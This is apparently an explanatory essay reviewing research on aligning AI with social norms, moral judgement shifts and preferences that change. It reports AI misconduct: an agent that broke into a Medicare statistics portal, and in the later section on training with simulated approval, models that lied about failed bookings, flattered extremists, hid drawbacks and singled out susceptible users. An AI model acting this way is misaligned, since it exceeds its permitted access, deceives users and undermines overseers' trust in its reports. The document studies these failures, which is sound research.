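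They are more persuasive about how much today's models already know. Designers used to worry that a cleaning robot would throw away a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers unless somebody wrote a penalty for it. They can now tell a robot that runs on a language model to act as a human janitor would, because the model already links phones with owners. But knowing a norm doesn't guarantee following it. The OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare statistics portal probably knew that people disapprove of breaking into servers.

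### Norms that change

Norms can also change quickly, as they did for smoking in public places. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) studied what happens when everyone has a personal assistant and norms keep changing. Their main simulations contain 1,000 user-assistant pairs. The user's values, the assistant's estimate of those values and the surrounding norms are each represented by a list of 60 numbers.

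At every step the user moves a little towards the current norms, and the assistant updates its picture of the user. The assistant also pulls the user towards that picture, which is always somewhat out of date. If norms move at a steady speed $v$, a single user with an assistant ends up behind them by

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v,$$

where $w$ is how quickly the user adapts alone, $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture, and $\alpha$ is the strength of its pull. With the paper's standard settings ($w=0.05$, $\lambda=0.1$, $v=0.002$), the gap is 0.04 without any pull. It doubles to 0.08 at a pull of 0.1 and reaches 0.24 at a pull of 0.5. Faster updating helps a good deal: with a pull of 0.1 and an assistant that updates five times as fast, the gap is only 0.048.

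In one simulation, the researchers suddenly changed the norms at step 30. Users whose assistants influenced them weakly recovered quickly, while those whose assistants influenced them strongly stayed far behind the new norms. The second group kept using their assistants because each user and assistant still agreed with each other.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant reduce its influence on the user and update its model of the user faster whenever the user's values lag behind social norms. This worked in simulation, where the program had access to the exact norms. A real assistant would have to estimate them from indirect evidence.

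The simulations used no human data and no language models, and the main result follows closely from the assumptions. Any pull towards the past must slow a user's adaptation to new norms, and the model defines success as staying close to current norms. Someone who resists a cruel new norm therefore counts as failing. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that strong attachment to older values might protect people when a society erodes human rights. The model is a reasonable argument for revising standards regularly, but it doesn't show which changes to accept or whether assistants actually pull people towards older norms.

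### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Some developers already write down the standards for their models. According to Tomašev and colleagues, Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec include broad objectives, prohibitions, rules and ways to resolve conflicts between them. Such documents also describe character traits, including honesty and care.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 contrasts rules with judgement. Tomašev and colleagues quote its view that clear rules make behaviour predictable and easier to evaluate, but "fail to anticipate every situation and can lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly". Judgement can adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations. An auditor could check in minutes whether a reminder app obeys the rule "never show the name of a medicine". An instruction to protect privacy as a good pharmacist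 would lets the app show the name when no one else is in the room and showing it does no harm, but two auditors might disagree about whether the app had followed the instruction.

A text affects a model's behaviour only if developers build it into training. In Constitutional AI, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. They can also have a person or another model score how well each answer follows the text, and use the score to calculate a reward. OpenAI's ratings of ChatGPT answers include such a score.

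The text is then one term in a weighted sum, and other terms can outweigh it. This may have happened with the flattering version of ChatGPT, which went against the Model Spec.

A single text can also make people more alike. Tomašev and colleagues extend their model to two groups whose surroundings favour opposite values, +1 and −1, and add a fixed constitution at 0. If the groups don't influence each other, they settle at

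$$\pm\frac{w}{w+p},$$

where $p$ is the strength of the pull that the constitution exerts through the assistants. When this pull is as strong as the users' own adaptation, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5, so half the difference between them disappears. This assumes that the text favours the same point for everybody. A text that asks the model to judge by context might do so much less, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest writing constitutions as families of principles for different contexts.

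### Conflicting and unjust norms

An assistant can have several roles at once. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital's head of compliance who needs a quick briefing for the board about a suspected leak of a contractor's spreadsheet. A helpful assistant would write it immediately, but one that protects patients would first ask what the spreadsheet contained and who may know about it. The board, the patients and the contractor also want different things from the briefing.

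Bao and colleagues think the system should recognise such conflicts, ask for missing facts and apply firm limits, such as privacy rules, before it weighs anything else. They tested four current models on 91 invented prompts of this type. Only 13.7% of the responses handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2% if partial successes count. They built the prompts to expose this weakness and present the test as a demonstration, so the figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Many of the failed answers looked cautious or factually precise, and an ordinary check of helpfulness and safety could have passed them.

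Unjust norms are a more serious problem. Leibo and colleagues admit that appropriate behaviour isn't always good behaviour, since many societies once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research which found that unrewarding office chores fall mostly to women, who both volunteer and are asked more often than men. An office assistant that learned from this pattern would keep asking women to take the minutes. People also sometimes break a norm to weaken it, as Rosa Parks did. A system that learned right and wrong from what her society punished would have learned that she was wrong.

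Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that they don't want systems to follow whatever norms exist. In the stricter version of their proposal, developers must be able to justify a standard to everyone it affects, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Slavery fails that test. But this answer relies on a moral principle to choose among norms, so somebody has to defend the principle and decide which objections are reasonable. It also requires the people who would object to have a say, and enslaved people had none.

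New technology creates situations that no norm covers yet. The norms for pharmacists are a starting point for the reminder app, but no pharmacist stays with a patient all day and listens for visitors. People will have to decide whether they want a phone to do that. Until they do, neither custom nor a survey of existing norms can provide a standard for it.

### Who writes the standard and who checks it

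The company that sells a model usually writes its standard. Collective Constitutional AI, a project that Tomašev and colleagues describe, instead drew its principles from public deliberation. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on common tests of skills such as mathematics. This suggests that public input need not make a model less capable. Someone still has to choose whom to invite and turn their views into a text developers can use.

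Developers still need human judgements to check the model. In many cases, whether an answer respects the patient's privacy is a matter of opinion, so developers have to ask people, who disagree. If the developers fit one reward to all those judgements, they get the Borda count again. Critics can fairly say that much of the method stays the same.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that preferences remain useful as data. Using norms as the standard changes what people are asked, who is asked and what a minority view means. Suppose six out of ten patients like an app's reminder and the other four report that it revealed their illness to a colleague. The reminder is a moderate success if the target is what patients prefer on the whole, but if the standard is that an app must not expose a patient's illness without her consent, it has failed four times, and the six patients who liked it don't make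 up for that.

Developers increasingly save time by having language models, rather than people, judge a system's answers. Smart and colleagues found this practice in many of the alignment papers they read, and they warn that it could close off other ways for people to contest the system's values. It could also hide mistakes about context. If the judging model treats a kitchen and an open-plan office alike, it will approve the same reminder in both, and training will teach the app to send it.

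## Whether machines can follow how moral judgement shifts

A patient may want one reminder in her kitchen and another in an open-plan office. Treating the two places alike is a mistake only if the difference between them matters morally. Methods that adapt to context assume it does, and treat the change in what she wants as information about her values. Someone who prefers a single fixed reward can object that people's answers also vary with mood and tiredness, and that a system shouldn't copy every change of mind.

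The two sides also disagree about whether machines can follow shifts in moral judgement. Even if these shifts are meaningful, a system can use them only if it can identify its situation and predict how that situation affects people's judgement.

### Contextual MoralChoice

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how much a change of circumstances shifts the moral judgements of people and language models. Their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, contains 302 dilemmas from an earlier collection. Each sets a rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law", against some good that breaking the rule would achieve. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

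The researchers had a language model rewrite the dilemmas in up to three ways and then reviewed the results. The first spells out the consequences, here that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The second adds emotion, here a recording of the hostages' terrified screams. The third changes the relationship, so that the hostages are the reader's own family. The two possible actions stay the same. Not every variation made sense for every dilemma, so there are 269 versions with consequences, 138 with emotion and 178 with a changed relationship.

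Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 language models on the dilemmas. They asked each model about each version 60 times, using three phrasings and both orders of the two actions, so that the result would depend less on wording. The shift is the share of rule-breaking answers in the changed version minus the share in the base version. A model that breaks the rule in 20 of 60 answers to the base version and 26 of 60 to the changed one has a shift of 0.10.

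They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw only one version of each dilemma, so the human shifts are differences between groups of people. In the base versions, people chose to break the rule 57% of the time. The table gives the average shifts, with 95% confidence intervals for people. Open models are those whose weights anyone can download.

| What changes | People, 20 dilemmas | Open models, 108 dilemmas | Closed models, 108 dilemmas |
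|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | 0.122 (0.05 to 0.19) | 0.048 | 0.063 |
| Emotion | 0.105 (0.04 to 0.18) | 0.058 | 0.077 |
| Consequences | 0.083 (0.04 to 0.13) | 0.111 | 0.091 |

People's judgements shifted most when the relationship changed, while most models' judgements shifted most when the text spelled out the consequences. All three changes clearly affected people, but their order is much less certain because the intervals overlap so much. Participants were also told to go with their gut feeling, and Sauter and Schirmer suggest that this may have weakened the effect of consequences, which take more thought. The participants were unpaid volunteers; 86% had a European background and 71% were under 35. People elsewhere may feel more or less strongly about family.

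The variation with consequences is supposed to make existing consequences more obvious, but the gang's "further crimes" don't appear in the base version at all. A reader who changes their judgement after learning about them is responding to a new reason. This variation also adds about ten words on average, while changing the relationship adds one or two. Sauter and Schirmer did not test morally irrelevant additions, so some of the models' shift may be a response to extra text in favour of one option.

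### Agreement on base cases and on shifts

Sauter and Schirmer tested whether a model that agrees with people about ordinary cases also changes its answers when people change theirs. They sorted the answers to each base dilemma into three classes (break the rule, keep it, or roughly even) and counted how often a model and the people fell into the same class. For each variation, they then calculated a rank correlation, which is high if the model shifted more on the dilemmas where people shifted more.

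GPT-4.1 agreed with people on half the base cases, but the correlation between its shifts in judgement and theirs was −0.12 for consequences. OpenHermes, a much smaller model, agreed on only 35% of the base cases, but its correlations were 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for emotion. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that agreement on base cases and agreement on shifts are largely separate, so a test on fixed cases can't show whether a model follows people's shifts.

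This seems right for any single model but too strong as a general claim. The five models that agreed with people on at least half of the base cases had an average correlation of 0.29 across the three variations, compared with 0.07 for the seven models that agreed on 35% or less. Agreement on base cases therefore predicts agreement on shifts, but only weakly.

The human sample is also small for this purpose. If the survey divided 132 people evenly among four versions, about 33 people judged each version of a dilemma. The difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 0.12, which is as large as the average human shift. Even a model that followed human judgement perfectly would therefore get a mediocre correlation. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only six of the study's 66 correlations do.

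Individual dilemmas show more clearly where models go wrong. One is about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the text described the harm a ban would prevent, people's judgements shifted moderately, but some models reversed their answer completely. In another, a soldier has orders to stand down while civilians are at risk. Here, all three variations shifted people's judgements a lot but hardly changed the models' answers, perhaps because developers train models to follow instructions.

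Models that rarely broke a rule in the base versions shifted about as much as models that often did. An auditor who tests a reminder app only when no one else is present could therefore be overconfident about how it behaves around other people.

The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Letting a model reason before it answers made little difference in the two models the researchers tried.

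### The same patients in ten sessions

Random indecision can't explain the average human shift. If people sometimes pick the option they like less, and do so equally often in both versions, their errors alone won't make the share who break the rule differ between versions. Such errors hide part of a real shift. If every answer has a 13% chance of being reversed, a true shift of 0.165 looks like one of 0.122.

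People contradict themselves, which makes it hard to tell whether one person's judgement depends on the situation. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked participants which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs were repeated in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse.

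In one of the controversial pairs, patient A would gain 25 years of life, has two elderly dependents and has been waiting for five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one dependent and has been waiting for seven years. Of all the answers, 63% favoured A. The typical participant went against her own usual choice about 14% of the time, although nothing relevant had changed. For the three controversial pairs the figure was between 12% and 14%, and for the three easy pairs it was 1% or less. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

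Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to explain why people changed their answers. They estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used those weights to score the patients. The closer two patients' scores were, the less stable the person's choice between them, much as the model assumes. Carelessness seems a less likely explanation, since people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice.

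A system that learns from one person has difficulty telling noise from the effect of context. Suppose a patient slightly prefers to see the name of her medicine wherever she is, and picks something else 13% of the time. If the system records one choice at home and one at work, the two will differ with probability $2 \times 0.87 \times 0.13$, or about 23%, and place will seem to matter to her when it doesn't. With three choices in each place, the chance that she always picks the name in one and never in the other is only 0.3%. Separating noise from context therefore requires repeated choices in the same situation, which most preference datasets don't include.

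### Reasons behind the choices

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked people to explain such choices. They interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined serving on a hospital committee that allocates kidneys. Each participant said which patient features should count and then chose between patients in three pairs. The researchers took two of these pairs from the earlier study because people had found them hard, and the participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

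Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't express. The researchers had told them that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and several then counted waiting time only once it reached that range. One spoke of "hitting that 5 year mark where you know morbidity becomes an issue". Others cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, or counted only young dependents. Obesity mattered to some if the patient seemed responsible for it, but not if it came from a genetic condition.

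Such a rule can look like noise when researchers fit a simple model to the answers. Suppose a participant ignores waiting time below five years. She treats patients who have waited one and three years alike, but puts a patient who has waited six years ahead of one who has waited four. A model that gives every year the same weight has to treat both two-year gaps equally, so it will get at least one of them wrong. The researcher may then conclude that the participant was inconsistent, although the participant applied her rule perfectly.

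Thresholds can't explain the instability that Boerstler and colleagues found, because their participants contradicted themselves about identical pairs. In the interviews, four of the 20 people changed their opinions as they talked, and six were unsure of some judgements. Someone who changes her mind after thinking is neither making a random error nor responding to a new situation. A system that averages her early and late answers would give weight to a view she has given up.

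Keswani and colleagues think a good model should capture people's considered rules but not their mistakes in applying them. The interviews suggest what those rules look like, though 20 people are too few to show how common each one is. People may also invent a tidy reason after choosing on instinct.

Having few answers makes all this harder, so researchers often use active learning, in which a program chooses the questions. MORAL does something similar when it picks pairs of runs to narrow down a person's weights. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested active learning on simulated people whose preferences were noisy, changed partway through, or had a different form from the one the program assumed.

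One of the two methods asks about the pair that its current model separates least clearly, and real people's answers are least stable on such pairs. With this kind of noise, the other method, which uses Bayesian statistics, still learned faster than a program that asked random questions. But active learning lost most or all of its advantage when the simulated person's weights varied a lot from answer to answer, or when she used thresholds but the program assumed a weighted sum. When her preferences changed drastically and there were many features, it did no better than random questions and sometimes worse, because its earlier questions had been chosen to suit her old preferences.

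An experiment could settle how much of the variation is information rather than noise. Over some weeks, the same people would repeatedly judge three versions of each dilemma: the original, one with a changed relationship, and one with a change that nobody thinks matters, such as the day of the week. If changing the relationship shifts a person's answers more than changing the day or repeating the same version does, the shift is not noise. The researchers would then show people any of their own answers that conflict and ask which they stand by. This would separate considered exceptions from reactions they regret, at least in their own view.

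### Favouring one's own family

A system may be wrong to copy a shift in moral judgement even when the shift is stable and repeatable. A father might break the law to get medicine for his daughter but not for a stranger. Many people would understand him, and might think less of a father who felt no such pull. If he managed the waiting list for kidneys and moved his daughter to the top, the same bond would be shifting his judgement in the same direction, but most people would call it corruption.

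Choices alone don't show which description fits. In the survey, the share of people who broke the rule rose from 57% to 69% when the person at risk was someone close to them. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to adding about 0.53 to the score for breaking the rule. One developer could treat the 0.53 as the value of loyalty and keep it in the reward, while another could treat it as a bias and subtract it. Both would predict exactly the same answers, so collecting more answers of this kind could never show which developer was right.

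Sauter and Schirmer show that the developer has this choice. They recorded the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on pairs of base and changed dilemmas and averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas where the model's judgement had shifted more. Adding a multiple of this average to the model's activity made it more sensitive to a relationship, and subtracting it removed the shift. Scores on general tests fell by one to three percentage points. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need less of this sensitivity and a personal assistant more, but warn that copying shifts in human judgement could build in human biases.

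Researchers could gather more evidence by asking people to judge the same case as the patient's father, as a stranger lower on the list, and as a member of the committee that writes the rules. The kidney interviews used the committee's point of view, and almost all participants volunteered that race, gender and religion should not count. If people accept a preference for family even when they imagine being the stranger, that supports treating it as a value in that setting, but if they accept it only as the father, it looks more like a bias.

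But this test relies on the moral premise that a judgement deserves more respect if people would accept it from every position. Someone who believes parents have special duties to their children can reject that premise, because she thinks a father has no obligation to see things from the stranger's side. Experiments can show which premise people hold and how firmly they hold it, but not that it is correct, so a person or institution still has to decide what the system should do and answer for the decision. Role standards are one reasonable way to decide. They would allow the assistant on the father's phone to help him put his daughter first, but would not allow the program that manages the waiting list to do so.

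### Similar situations and different ones

Contextual MoralChoice gives the model a full written description of each dilemma, but a phone has to infer where its owner is and then whether an unfamiliar situation is more like the office or the kitchen.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied a version of the second problem. They collected people's moral ratings of actions described in words, along with judgements from people and language models of how similar the actions were. A simulated agent then chose among the actions over 1,000 rounds and learned from the ratings. The agent couldn't change which actions it treated as similar, so if it received a low rating for stealing sweets, how quickly it avoided other wrongs depended on whether it treated them as similar to that theft.

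Agents whose similarity judgements were closer to people's learned the ratings faster and chose fewer bad actions along the way. Wynn and colleagues also analysed a simplified case mathematically and found that errors about how new actions relate to familiar ones did more harm than errors about how the familiar ones relate to each other. The study covered only actions, but the same problem arises with situations, such as when a neighbour visits the patient. If the phone classifies the visit as another evening at home, it will apply the wrong lesson, however many such evenings it has recorded.

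### The cost of misreading the place

In the earlier home-and-work example, half the patient's doses are due in each place. Matching the reminder to the place has an average value of 0.75, and sending the neutral prompt everywhere has a value of 0.645. Matching is therefore better only if the phone identifies the place accurately enough to keep the average above 0.645.

If the phone takes home for work, it sends nothing at home, which is worth 0.20 to her instead of 0.80. If it takes work for home, it shows the name of the medicine at work, which is worth 0.30 instead of 0.70. A mistaken reminder is therefore worth 0.25 on average. If the phone misreads either place with probability $e$, adapting is worth

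$$0.75(1-e) + 0.25e = 0.75 - 0.5e.$$

This equals 0.645 when $e = 0.21$. A phone that is wrong more than 21% of the time does worse than one that ignores the place. The same calculation applies if the phone locates her correctly but has learned the reverse of her wishes.

If the phone has a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, it can adapt when that chance is low and otherwise send the neutral prompt. With these scores, naming the medicine is best when the chance that she is at home is above 67%, the neutral prompt is best between 7% and 67%, and sending nothing is best below 7%.

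| Chance of misreading the place | Always adapts | Neutral prompt when unsure | Always neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.645 |
| 0.10 | 0.700 | 0.708 | 0.645 |
| 0.21 | 0.645 | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.653 | 0.645 |
| 0.40 | 0.550 | 0.645 | 0.645 |

With the fallback, adapting still helps a little when the phone is wrong three times in ten, and it never does worse than the neutral prompt. The fallback is probably the best answer to people who think machines judge situations too poorly to adapt, but it works only if the phone's confidence is accurate. If the phone reports 90% confidence that she is at home but is right only 60% of the time, it will show the name of the medicine when the neutral prompt would have been better.

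The averages also weigh the two mistakes too similarly. A missing reminder at home lowers the score by 0.60, compared with 0.40 for showing the name on the screen at work. But the phone can remind her again ten minutes later, while her colleagues can't forget what they have read. If showing the name at work counted as −0.70 instead of 0.30, always adapting would score $0.75 - e$. The break-even point would then fall from 0.21 to about 0.105, so the phone would have to be right roughly nine times in ten.

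A trial could measure the real error rate, which nobody can calculate from an example. For the first few weeks, the app would send every patient the neutral prompt while recording its guesses about where she is and who is nearby, along with its confidence in each. She would confirm or correct a sample of these guesses. Researchers would then know how often the app gets each situation wrong and whether its confidence is accurate, without having exposed any patient's medicine.

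In the second stage, the trial would randomly assign each dose either the neutral prompt or an adaptive reminder, which would use the fallback when the phone's confidence is low. That evening, the patient would report whether she had wanted a different reminder and whether anyone else had seen the one she got. If the adaptive version did better on both measures, the case for it would be strong, at least for reminders. The trial would have to include times when the patient has visitors at home or is alone at the office, because a phone could identify the usual places almost perfectly and still be wrong about who is there.

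## Whether adapting to people also changes them

Such a trial would count a reminder as a success if the patient said that evening that she hadn't wanted a different one. The app could get that answer by sending the reminders she already wants or by changing what she wants. If her colleagues have all seen the name of her medicine in its reminders by March, she may no longer care who reads it, and the trial would then count reminders that show the name as successes.

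Any system rewarded for satisfying people has an opportunity to earn more reward by changing what they want. Adapting more closely to each person may make this problem worse, because a system that can predict what pleases someone may also be able to predict what would change her mind.

### Which version of a person to satisfy

The methods so far take the person's reward function as something to discover. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change in response to what the system does. They describe a person at time $t$ by a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers anything that affects her judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The system's action $a_t$ affects both the outside situation $s$ and the person, so the model needs the probability

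$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

The same action can now get different scores depending on which version of the person judges it, so the instruction "satisfy the person" is incomplete until somebody says which version counts.

Suppose a patient wants neutral prompts at work. On the first day, the app can send a neutral prompt, which doesn't change her view. It can also send a friendly note saying that colleagues rarely look at each other's phones, or a frightening message that exaggerates the danger of missing a dose. Either of these changes her mind, and on the second day the app shows the name of the medicine. The table gives invented scores for the two days.

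| Plan | By her original view | By her view each day | By her view at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt on both days | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Friendly note, then the name | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 |
| Frightening message, then the name | 0.0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.0 + 1.0 = 1.0 | 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9 |

The neutral prompts are best by her original view. The friendly note is best if each day is judged by the view she holds that day. The frightening message is best by her final view, because she has come to believe it saved her from a serious mistake.

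Tomašev and colleagues mention the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to combine a person's past, present and future values in a weighted total, but somebody still has to choose the weights. If only this patient's original and final views count, the frightening message scores highest unless her original view has at least 41% of the weight.

### Why none of the eight readings is satisfactory

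Carroll and colleagues compare eight readings of the instruction. Several use inaction as a baseline, meaning the views the person would have held if the system had done nothing.

| Reading | How it scores a plan | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | By her view at the start | Holds her to views she may outgrow |
| Real-time | Each moment by her view at that moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
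| Final | Everything by her view at the end | Makes persuasion pay even at the last step |
| Myopic | Only the present step, by her current view | Ignores later harm and limits what the system can do |
| Natural shifts | By the views she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on those views |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but only for plans that leave her views as they would have been | Often permits only inaction |
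| Privileged | By one view that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the view |
| Unambiguously desirable | Accepts only plans that every version of her finds at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

For the patient at work, the cautious readings all favour the neutral prompts, if those count as the baseline and she wouldn't have changed her mind by herself. That seems right, but the same numbers could describe a patient who is needlessly ashamed of a common illness. If the friendly note is true and frees her from a worry she has had for years, most people would want the app to send it. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence in their own examples look welcome. So no formula that uses only these scores can distinguish help from manipulation.

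Carroll and colleagues show that the initial reading can go badly wrong, although it looks safest because the system gains nothing directly from changing a person's views when only the initial ones count. In one example, a system decides whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want to see them, but if he became a believer he would want to see nothing else. If the system learns his reward after he has become a believer, then under the initial reading it should keep him a believer and bring him back if he loses interest. Learning his reward again every few months may not help, because he will keep asking for the same thing.

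In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. Judged by his original preferences, the system's best plan is to push him into poetry and keep encouraging him after he has come to hate it. The system then changes his preferences even though its reward ignores the change.

Existing methods roughly match some of these readings. Recommender systems, which choose posts or videos for each user, often train on clicks made at the time, so they come close to the real-time reading. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the final reading because people judge an answer after it has affected them. They may rate an answer higher because it flatters them or because its errors are hidden.

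Developers might make the system plan less far ahead to remove the incentive, but a system that considers only one day would never send the patient the friendly note, which lowers her satisfaction by 0.2 on the first day and raises it by 0.3 on each later day. Over six days or more, the frightening message also scores higher than the friendly note in the real-time reading, with a total of 5.0 against 4.9. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two cognitive states and a permanent change. If the changed person gives a higher average reward, a system that maximises real-time satisfaction will change her once it plans far enough ahead.

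But short planning can reward misleading headlines, which get clicks today but reduce readers' trust in the site later. Only longer planning takes that loss of trust into account. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

The examples are tiny, contain no human data, and assume that the system knows exactly how people will change. They show that each reading can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem either.

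### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what language models learn when they are rewarded for user approval. Another language model played the users and gave the feedback. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

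In all four settings, the trained models learned harmful ways to win approval. They encouraged users who wanted to do something destructive and agreed with extreme political opinions. When a booking failed without the user seeing it, the models claimed it had succeeded. When someone was unsure about a harmful choice, the models left out its drawbacks, and more of the simulated users then went ahead with it.

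Only the last of these results clearly involves changing what a person does. A model that lies about a booking wins approval without changing what the user wants, and one that agrees with a political extremist may only confirm what he already thinks. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that models exploit weaknesses in feedback than that they change people's preferences.

In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers made only 2% of the users likely to approve of harmful encouragement. Most worryingly, the model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and gave them that encouragement, while giving everybody else sensible advice. It did so even when a user's description didn't say outright that they were gullible.

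Harm of this kind is easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible and a model misleads all of them and nobody else, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues trained a model with 2% susceptible users, and it scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training total, improved the test results but did little to reduce the harm. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of their trips instead.

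No real people took part, and the researchers decided how the susceptible users would respond. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters. But the argument requires only a few users who reward bad advice and a model that can identify them, and both seem likely in a service with millions of users.

Paid annotators offer some protection here because a model normally has no information about which of them will judge its answer. It can therefore exploit only weaknesses that they tend to share, which is an advantage of a shared reward.

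### What feeds show people

Recommender systems have adapted to millions of real users for years. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm chose for people with what they said they wanted. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to reply, repost or otherwise engage. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in the algorithm's feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated each tweet without knowing which feed it came from.

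The tweets selected by Twitter's algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the user's political opponents, by 0.24. Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (0.06) but liked its political tweets less (−0.18). In Twitter's own tests, people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so time spent is a poor guide to which political posts they would choose.

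Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets that each user said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards opponents stayed at about the same level. Each feed was selected from only about twenty tweets, and a larger pool might have included civil ones from the other side. Even so, replacing clicks with stated preferences could reinforce the views people already hold.

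*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter), compared posts with users' values instead of their opinions of each post. Users reported their values in a questionnaire covering 19 basic values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. People reply to posts that anger them, and the algorithm counts those replies as interest. In 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Epstein describes this as a feedback loop that was particularly strong for Democrats.

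These audits measure what people see and, at most, how they feel just after reading it. To find out whether a feed changes opinions, researchers have to assign people to different feeds and compare their opinions later. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this with 4,965 active American users for about seven weeks in 2023.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to put Republican priorities such as immigration and crime first, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Across all questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching had no detectable effect on which party people identified with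 or how much they disliked the other side.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following those accounts after leaving the algorithmic feed. This may also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects. The users who started on the chronological feed had mostly chosen it over X's default, so they may respond differently from other people. But if the explanation is right, a system can have lasting effects that turning it off later won't reveal or reverse.

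The experiment shows that a system can change people's political opinions without having any political goal in its reward. It doesn't show that the algorithm shifted opinions *because* this earned it more engagement. The algorithm would have had the same effect if conservative posts just attracted more replies.

### Memory and flattery

Chatbots increasingly keep notes about their users, which could help them give better advice or make them more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, asking an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without this chat history. Another model judged whether each answer acknowledged any wrongdoing by the person asking.

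A short profile drawn from the user's conversations made three of the five models agree more often (Gemini 2.5 Pro by 45%, Claude Sonnet 4 by 33% and GPT 4.1 Mini by 16%). Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the full conversations but not with the profile. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either, so memory doesn't inevitably lead to flattery.

Part of the effect may have little to do with knowing the user. Llama 4 Scout also became 15% more agreeable when researchers gave it invented conversations that weren't the user's. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test for this, which compares a model's answers with no profile, with the user's own profile, and with the profile of someone as different from the user as possible. If the other person's profile increases flattery as much as the user's own, adaptation to the user isn't the cause.

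Jain and colleagues found that two models' political explanations moved towards the user's own views only when the model could infer those views accurately. In those cases, the shift was about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

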